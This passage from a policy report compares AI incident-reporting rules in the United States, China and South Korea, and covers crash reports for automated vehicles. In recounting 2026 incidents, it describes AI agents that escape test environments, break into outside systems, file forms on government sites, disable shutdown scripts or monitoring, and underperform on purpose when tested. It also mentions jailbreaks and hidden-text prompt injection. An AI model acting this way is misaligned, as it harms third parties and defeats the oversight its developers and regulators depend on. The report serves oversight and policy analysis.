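A law could require a report whenever an AI agent enters, or tries to enter, an outside computer system without permission. This would cover Hugging Face, Medicare and the companies that Claude and Gemini hacked, but not the egg incident. It would cover RubyGems if there was credible evidence of an attempt to exploit a flaw. It would probably miss the visa applications, because anyone may open that form on the State Department's website. To cover those, lawmakers would need to add a provision on unauthorised dealings with public authorities,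 and later incidents would no doubt expose other gaps. Companies could report totals for lesser failures on a schedule, which would show officials a trend without a separate filing for each one.

### Candour, investigators and the developers left out

A safe harbour addresses companies' fear that their reports will be used against them. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and California later sued the company over the security practices behind the attack. The state may have had a good case without the report, but other companies could still conclude that it is safer to say less. However, a safe harbour could let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting quickly. Running a pilot first, as GovAI suggests, would let governments try a narrow version, such as one that protects a company from penalties for a near miss but not from claims by people it has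 harmed.

Another way to encourage candour is to have companies report to an agency that does not regulate them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compared those run by regulators with those run by other agencies. It also treats the anonymity of the person reporting, and what happens after a report, as separate choices. A company might disclose a near miss to an agency that cannot fine it but hide the same incident from the AI Office. The regulator would then know less, so this arrangement suits near misses better than attacks with victims.

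Independent investigations would cost more than any of the other proposals and give outsiders access to commercial secrets. GovAI would limit them to sufficiently serious cases, which seems right, because there are too few qualified investigators to examine every escape. According to the brief, the voluntary inquiries of 2026 produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Unless the law requires otherwise, a company that invites an investigator can decide what the investigator may see.

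The recommendations concern frontier developers, but some of the danger comes from other sources. Matias and Zhang are more worried by a June demonstration at the University of Toronto than by the Hugging Face attack. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with their copies, so it would have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting to cover open models and agents too, with evidence from people other than the developer.

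### Pressure for new rules in Australia and Britain

By November, the Medicare breach had also led the Australian government to plan tougher regulation of AI, according to Information Age. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A reporting rule that fits the case would need to name an office that receives reports, so that a company could not comply by emailing a public inbox. The deadline would have to start when the company has good reason to suspect a breach, because OpenAI's month of silence could have been legal under a deadline that started when the company finished investigating.

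In November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for stronger safeguards, citing agents that had broken out of tests and accessed government systems. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. The others include controls on training and internal use, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and protection for whistleblowers.

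## The United States in 2026: federal incident disclosure and proposed reporting laws

In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, no federal law required AI developers to report that a model had behaved dangerously. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company could discover alarming behaviour in a test and have no clear duty to disclose it unless the case involved a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or the rules of a particular industry. Since then, the White House has told developers to report incidents and three agencies have published guidance on how to report them, but Congress has not required them to by law.

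### What securities and data-breach rules cover

A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances. Because the rule is meant to protect shareholders, a very large company could leave an alarming incident undisclosed if it cost the company little. The rule does not cover privately held developers.

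All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, and federal laws add similar duties for some companies in health care and finance. These laws would apply if an AI agent exposed medical records, but not if it broke into a system and found only software.

Congress created a broader federal duty in 2022 with a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, but the duty has not yet taken effect. Under the planned rule, operators would report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, missed its September target. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting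 White House review on 10 November. The rule will mostly produce reports from victims. A water company attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack but might not know whose agent it was.

### From voluntary testing to a demand for disclosure

The administration's first step was an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the order as focused on "voluntary preclearance", meaning that developers may let the government examine a model before they release it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, tests the models together with a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the term also appears in recent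 federal documents, where it refers to systems that already exist.

Developers may have had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It gives no examples.

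On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord. It supports outside audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted doubts about enforcement before the text was public.

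Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in a test had filed visa applications on a live government website, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

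The case was an awkward choice because Anthropic itself had reported the visa applications to the government. A public warning prompted by a company's own disclosure could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). It also adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

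Michael was still working with companies on a standard procedure in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the task force and the six companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). None of the announced deadlines is for the reporting system.

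Michael will have to decide what "immediately" means, including whether the time runs from the event or from its detection. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly quickly after detection but more than two months after the event. The police complained about the whole delay since July.

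### Whether developers have to comply

The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, although its language sounds like law and some accounts describe disclosure as mandatory. Biden's 2024 survey of developers relied on the Defense Production Act, whereas the published accounts of the October demand name no statute and describe the consequences of not responding only in general terms. The accord also carries no penalties for missing its deadlines, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. On this evidence, ignoring the demand would not in itself break federal law.

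A developer might still face legal action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its products, for example by concealing a known security weakness. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. Merken and Scarcella list both possibilities, but these laws punish deception or recklessness after the fact and do not require a company to report an AI system's escape from a test by a set deadline.

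Companies also have practical reasons to cooperate. The government tests their models before release, and if ARI is right that officials have been holding releases back, few developers would want to be caught hiding an incident. This pressure may work well on a company that will soon need a favourable decision from the government, but it is a poor substitute for a rule because officials can apply it unevenly and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has complied.

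### Control incidents and near misses

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives developers a much clearer idea of what to report. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and informing the public.

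A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has placed on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The action can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

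The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that create a risk of a control incident but don't become one. For example, an agent might find an unsecured route out of its test environment, and an engineer might close the route before the agent uses it. The developer has still learned that its environment was insecure.

The guidance classifies an event as a control incident if the AI is the source of the problem, and as a cybersecurity incident if the target is a computer system or its information. An event can be both, but many are only one.

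| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a test and breaks into another company's system | Yes | Yes |
| An agent in a test files forms on a live government website | Yes | Not in the usual sense |
| An agent moves money without permission | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
| Criminals steal a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out passwords | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |

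This definition would have covered the main break-ins of 2026. Unlike most of California's categories, it does not require a death, injury or billion-dollar loss, and unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not exempt research before release. It also covers a model that misbehaves without deceiving anyone.

The word "significant" leaves developers a lot of discretion. An agent that buys eggs when its user asked only for the price has made an unauthorised financial transaction, which is one of the guidance's examples, but the agencies presumably do not want reports of purchases this minor. They advise developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a severity scale as a subject for future work. Until they publish one, two companies could treat the same event differently and both claim to follow the guidance.

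The NSA has added to the uncertainty by announcing a narrower definition of control incidents than the one in the guidance. Its announcement described them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), but the guidance also includes actions that affect only the developer's internal systems. A company reading the announcement might not report an agent that disabled its monitoring inside a sealed test, even though officials would want that warning. The longer definition in the guidance is the better one to follow.

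### What to record and where to send it

Developers can report little about an agent's behaviour without evidence, so the guidance asks them to preserve it, reconstruct what the agents did, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. According to Hoefer, it also asks them to analyse the root cause, report on the response, and strengthen controls before the agents resume work. Tamper-resistant logs are a sensible precaution because a capable agent may be able to alter ordinary records of its own actions.

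Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim noticed first. Drills should include reporting, so that staff know whom to call in an emergency.

Reports of incidents and near misses can go to NIST, where CAISI is based, or to the NSA or CISA. CAISI tests models, the NSA has intelligence about foreign attackers, and CISA helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. An agency that tests new models could use a report on one developer's agent to design tests for another developer's agent. But a company may be less candid with an agency whose test results could affect its next release.

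CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that an office receiving developers' reports should be independent of the companies. Independence from politicians matters too, since a president who has promoted an AI company may not welcome evidence that its models are unsafe.

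The October guidance is voluntary, but it could gain legal force in states that can accept strict enough federal guidance in place of some of their own rules. California's designation could make the guidance enforceable against developers that choose to follow it. The state has not designated it, and would first have to decide that recommendations count as reporting requirements, which is far from certain.

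### What the bills in Congress would require

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the main House bill devoted to incident reports, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious ones. PYMNTS mentions no penalty for a developer that fails to report.

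The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. If a developer found in testing that its model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it would have a week to tell the government, even if the model had not malfunctioned and nobody outside the company had used it. California has no comparable deadline for a test result, though the finding might appear in a quarterly summary up to three months later.

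The bill leaves the hardest decisions to the Commerce Department, which would choose which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. This would let officials adjust the rules as models change, but writing the rules could take years. Khan points out that four years after the 2022 law on infrastructure, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under it. Congress could avoid a long wait by putting a provisional definition in the bill and letting the department revise it. The October definition of a control incident would be a reasonable starting point.

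The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and puts a broad definition, covering any loss of control, in the statute itself. The two approaches would lead to different results if an agent escaped from a test but its developer stopped it before it did any damage.

| Rule or proposal | Would the developer have to report the escape? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that meets the law's other conditions |
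| October federal guidance | No, but the agencies ask it to |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Within seven days, if the Commerce Department's thresholds cover it |
| FRONTIER Act | Within 72 hours |

A bill could set different deadlines for different types of incident, as the EU's Code does for different kinds of harm. Seven days seems long for an escaped agent that may still be active, and 72 hours seems short for an ambiguous test result.

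Senators have been considering a proposal that relies less on automatic reports. It would let the commerce secretary ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm, under a legal "duty of care". Officials could request details that a standard form would not cover, but without incident reports they may not have the reason they need to ask.

In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal law that would adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states. Khan warns that Congress could easily override the states first, because cancelling a state law takes one sentence, while writing test methods and training assessors takes years. In the meantime, the state duty would be gone and the federal one would not yet work. This is a good reason to keep state reporting rules in force until a federal office is receiving reports.

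None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Reporting how much AI research AI does

ARI would require developers to report safety incidents promptly and to report every quarter on how AI systems are taking over more of the work of building better AI systems. This automation may cause some of the largest changes in risk even when nothing goes wrong, so incident reports alone could miss it.

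ARI gives several reasons for treating research automation separately. Faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner and make safety standards obsolete before the government's next review. People also tend to supervise less as automation grows, so a reporting system will be harder to establish later. Nobody knows whether automated research will speed itself up without limit or stall. Companies hold much of the evidence on that question and have commercial reasons not to share it.

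The plan copies how American public companies report to investors, with a filing every quarter and an extra one when something important changes. A developer that discovered a major jump in automation on Thursday 4 March 2027 would have four business days, until Wednesday 10 March, to report it. It would also have to state which measures in its safety framework the change had triggered.

The main figures would be ones that an examiner can check:

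- the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work, in each of four broad categories of research activity;
- the share of the AI systems' output that a person examined.

Developers could include estimates of how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to show whether human supervision was meaningful. Under ARI's test, people must be able to step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and must actually do so. They must also have enough information and resources to check the work, and must not receive so much that they can only skim it.

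A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips for research. In the first quarter, 20,000 of them run agents that work without human direction. The agents produce 10,000 pieces of work, and staff check 1,000. In the next quarter, the agents use 40,000 chips and produce 50,000 pieces, while staff still check 1,000. The agents' share of computing has doubled from 20% to 40%, and the share of their work that staff check has fallen from 10% to 2%. No model has caused an incident, and the company may not have started a new training run.

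A compute threshold would not capture this change, which is in how the company uses a model after training it. Two developers could each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and look identical to a regulator, even if one used its model to answer customers' questions and the other used its model to run most of its laboratory. Automated research could also speed up the efficiency gains that let developers train capable models using less compute than a fixed threshold.

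ARI's plan shares some of this problem because it applies only to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company whose automated researchers had become very good at saving compute might fall outside the plan when its filings would be most interesting. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a test based on capabilities. The spending test improves on California's revenue test in one respect, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing.

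The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for work on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined figures once a year. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for honestly reporting an uncomfortable figure.

### The trouble with measuring research automation

A developer could also report how often its agents succeed. For example, it might estimate that in October its agents completed 40% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 20% in March.

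Such figures would be useful to a regulator, since a doubling in seven months is a reason to pay attention, but they would not show what share of all research the agents did. If staff gave agents 100 tasks in March and 10,000 in October, the success rate would not reflect most of the growth. Staff might also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the rate down. ARI's measure of computing share would show the growth in use, and its measure of human review would add information that success rates don't provide.

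Success rates are also harder for an examiner to check than the measures ARI prefers, because someone has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and a company under pressure to look cautious could choose lower estimates. Computing records are harder to adjust, but they measure effort rather than progress. A developer would report a high share if its agents wasted computing on failed experiments, and a low share if they made a major discovery with little computing. A regulator would need both kinds of figure to interpret either one.

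A more basic objection to plans for monitoring recursive self-improvement, raised by Khan, is that there is no agreed way to measure it. Khan argues that a duty to track something nobody can define cannot bind anyone. The objection is strong against OpenAI's June plan, which would have companies track their progress towards recursive self-improvement and leave the government to develop the method. It is weaker against ARI's plan, because counting chips and reviewed outputs does not require a theory of self-improvement.

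The definition of autonomous work would still cause disputes. If an engineer gives an agent a goal on Monday and reads its results on Friday, the regulator would have to decide whether the work in between was autonomous. A company could lower its figure for autonomous work by having someone click "approve" every hour. ARI's conditions for meaningful supervision are meant to prevent this, but an examiner would have to watch how people work, since a log of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the output. Later rules would also have to set the threshold for a "material change." If it is too low, officials will receive a filing for every new model, and if it is too high, the quarterly report will usually reach them before a separate filing does.

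These problems seem manageable for a reporting requirement, because imperfect figures can still show a trend if the method stays the same. They would be much more serious for a legal limit. California's SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research, so whether a company has to stop work could depend on a disputed definition. If regulators collected the figures for a year or two before setting any cap, they would learn which definitions work in practice.

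## China and South Korea: filings, updates and incident reports

China began collecting filings from AI developers in March 2022, and more than four years later Congress was still debating federal reporting rules. China's first rule requires companies to tell the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), about recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. A similar duty for generative AI followed in August 2023. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American and European laws because its main safety duties start at a compute threshold.

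China has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November, so companies' duties are spread across several regulations. The filing duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means services that let people express views in public or could move them to act together. These duties do not depend on training compute, so a small chatbot open to everyone will probably need a filing, while a much larger model used only inside a company's own factories may not.

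### How a company files an algorithm

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, search rankings, software that generates content, and systems that assign work, such as those that match delivery orders with couriers. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company must file its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the text it plans to publish. In the self-assessment, the company explains how the algorithm works, what data it uses, how someone might abuse it and what safeguards are in place.

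If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must then display the number in its app or on its website. If any of the filed information changes, such as the algorithm's field of use, the company has 10 working days to update the filing. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

### The extra filing for generative AI

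Generative AI products in China need two filings, one with the central regulator for the algorithm and one with the regulator's provincial office for the generative service, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not apply to the internal use that California's quarterly summaries cover.

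For the second filing, a company submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical committee known as TC260 set out the tests in a 2024 document, which a national standard has since replaced. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to other people's rights and unreliable answers. It sets numerical pass marks:

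- staff must check at least 4,000 random items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable;
- the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of at least 1,000 test questions;
- it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. These pass marks are much more specific than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, but they cover only what a chatbot says, so a model that meets them all could still be able to break into a computer network.

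In practice, companies complete this filing before they open a service to the public, so it resembles a licence. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office.

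### When a model changes

It is harder to tell when a new version of a generative model needs a new filing. Under TC260's document, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the document does not define "important". China's 2018 rules on online services require a new security assessment when new technology greatly changes a service's influence on public opinion, when its user numbers rise sharply, or when harmful content spreads despite the company's safeguards.

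Extending an AI service to a new kind of device can also lead to a filing. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple had completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

Updates seem to be rare. In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded a change to just one filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), although more than 1,100 services were already on its list and AI companies often revise their models. Some companies may submit a new version as a new service, which would not count as a change. Even so, it seems that the regulator's record of a model can go out of date without anyone correcting it.

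### 1,245 services, and little about any of them

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions that use a filed model. The earlier figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

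| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites a report that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. One service can use several models and some models never reach the public, so the difference does not mean that half the developers ignored the rules.

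The public list of generative services gives little more than each service's name, company, location, filing date and number. The algorithm registry adds a short description of each algorithm's purpose and how it works. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment studied that registry in 2022, soon after the first entries appeared. They found that companies had to give officials far more than the public could see, including information about training data and the self-assessment.

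The lists show which companies offer which services and how fast the industry is growing. They do not include test scores, what a model refused to answer or how much compute went into it. They also omit services that failed the review or withdrew, so nobody outside the government can tell how strict it is.

A separate rule requires apps to show the name and number of the filed model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users could then check whether an app relies on a model that turns out to have a serious flaw. European and American reporting laws don't require an equivalent label for consumers.

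### Reporting a cybersecurity incident within hours

Since 1 November 2025, China has required anyone who runs a network there, or provides services through one, to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The regulator argued that prompt reports help contain the damage, and pointed to similar duties in the United States, the EU, Australia and India, according to a question-and-answer page carried by Huanqiu. China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, gives the deadlines.

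| Who runs the affected system | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An operator of critical infrastructure | The agency responsible for protecting it, and the police | 1 hour |
| A central government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Anyone else, including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

In China, a provincial office that receives a report of an incident in one of the two most serious categories must pass it to the national regulator within an hour. An AI company that discovers such an incident at 10 a.m. must report it by 2 p.m., so the national regulator should know by 3 p.m. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

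A company can say little after four hours, so its first report may cover only the systems involved, the time and place, the effects so far and the response. Under the translation, the company has 24 hours to add the likely cause, the possible attackers and other missing details. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, says only that the company must supply them in a timely manner. A final report on causes, harm, responsibility and lessons is due within 30 days after the response ends.

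Lawyers disagree about which incidents companies must report. Chinese standards sort incidents into four levels, and Zhong Lun advises that companies need not report those at the lowest. An incident reaches the next level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the reporting deadlines apply at every level. Zhong Lun's reading looks stronger, because the translated rules tell companies to classify an incident first and require reports only for the three higher levels.

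A company that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This is closer to a safe harbour than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, but officials decide whether to grant it, so a company cannot count on it. Late, false or missing reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. Zhong Lun adds that if a breach of these rules also violates the law on personal information, the fine could reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

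### Which AI failures these rules would catch

The definition of a cybersecurity incident includes software defects as well as attacks, so an AI agent could cause one without any human attacker. But the event must harm a network, an information system, or its data or applications, and also the country, society or the economy. If an agent deleted a hospital's records and caused losses of 6 million yuan, the hospital would have to report it. These rules would not apply if a chatbot gave a patient fatal advice, because every computer involved would have worked normally.

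Suppose a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The victim would have to report the break-in if it did enough harm. The developer's duty is less clear, since its own network might be undamaged. The rules require companies to make their security and maintenance contractors tell them about incidents, but that provision doesn't cover a developer that has no contract with the victim. A model that deceived its developer without damaging anything would almost certainly fall outside the rules.

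Still, China's financial threshold is more than a thousand times lower than the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so China's rules could cover many medium-sized accidents that California's would not. Under the generative AI rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, regardless of the amount of damage. The rules require prompt action but set no specific deadline.

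### Controlling content, and increasingly the models

These rules reflect the system's original purpose. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes experts working out much of the technical detail of Chinese AI rules while local officials mainly make sure the results fit socialist ideology. Enforcement has followed the same priority. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

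The regulator's concerns now extend beyond content. In September, an official from its cybersecurity bureau named five kinds of AI risk, according to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). They include extreme loss of control, for which the official cited the summer's escapes from test environments as evidence, and the dangers of agents that can run commands on a user's computer. The fourth category covers illegal content, dangerous biological research and lost jobs.

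TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published the same month, goes further, describing models that reportedly disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The framework is guidance, however, and the filing rules do not yet reflect it. A chatbot's filing still has to show how the company handles political questions, but no published rule requires developers to report that a model hid its abilities.

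A new Chinese law could extend reporting beyond the launch of a service, and perhaps to models in development. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

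Wang did not say who would receive these disclosures, how quickly, or whether the public would see them. The agency also promised a transition period, guidance to reduce the cost of compliance, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under supervision. China and the United States may eventually share some reports, since they agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

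### South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP

South Korea's AI Basic Act is meant to promote the AI industry as well as make it safe. Much of it concerns government support for research, training data, data centres and small companies, and it requires a national AI plan every three years. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for developing the industry, also enforces the safety duties.

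The strictest of these duties, in Article 32, apply only to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. Under the decree that implements the Act, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met all these criteria.

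As more models pass 10^26 FLOP, the other two conditions may come to decide who has to report, and they leave the ministry a lot of room for judgement. A company can count the operations used to train a model, but it cannot be sure whether officials will consider its technology among the most advanced.

A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle, and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the ministry. Article 32 does not set a reporting interval, such as California's three months, and leaves the submission details to a ministry notice. Officials can therefore adjust the schedule without a new law, but they could let it become so loose that reports arrive too late to be useful.

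The Act does not require developers to file a separate report within a set time after an incident. If an agent escaped from a test in Seoul, its developer would have to respond through its risk management system, but the ministry might learn of the escape only from a later submission. Other Korean rules give online companies 24 hours to report a hack of their systems. Like China's, these rules are better suited to a company that has been attacked than to one whose model has carried out an attack.

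The Act also sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by its use in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies and can ask the ministry to decide. If the system qualifies, the company must manage the risks, provide human oversight and keep records of its safety measures, but it does not have to send the ministry regular reports.

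### Small fines, and a year without them

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results on the company's behalf. The developers most likely to cross 10^26 FLOP are American or Chinese, so without this rule the ministry would have nobody in Korea to hold responsible.

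South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in California. A company cannot be fined just for failing to submit its results. The ministry would first have to investigate and order it to comply, and could fine it only for ignoring the order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027.

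The grace period fits the Act's aim of helping the industry grow, and it sacrifices little safety while no model meets the Article 32 test. A $20,000 fine will hardly worry a company that can afford a training run large enough to meet that test, so the ministry will have to rely mainly on its power to order a company to correct a violation or suspend the conduct behind it.

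## Automated vehicles: what years of mandatory crash reports show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, has been collecting incident reports on one kind of AI since 2021. On 29 June of that year, it issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order has remained in force through a change of president and has produced thousands of reports.

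It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems.

NHTSA (2021) noted when it justified the order that crashes of such vehicles had already killed several people, and it expected more. Its older reporting rules were little help. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers filed those reports only once a quarter, and only if someone had already alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automation.

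### Who reports, and which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the companies it names, currently 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. They must report a crash on a public road if it caused a listed kind of harm and the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting on the grounds that its system handed control back just before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash.

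The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which includes an unverified allegation in a complaint, a lawsuit or the news. Suppose a carmaker reads on Monday 1 June 2026 that one of its cars hit a cyclist while driver assistance was on. Its report is due by Saturday 6 June, even if the company doubts the story. A company that files a late, incomplete or false report can be fined up to $27,874 a day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

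### How the deadlines changed

| Type of crash | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
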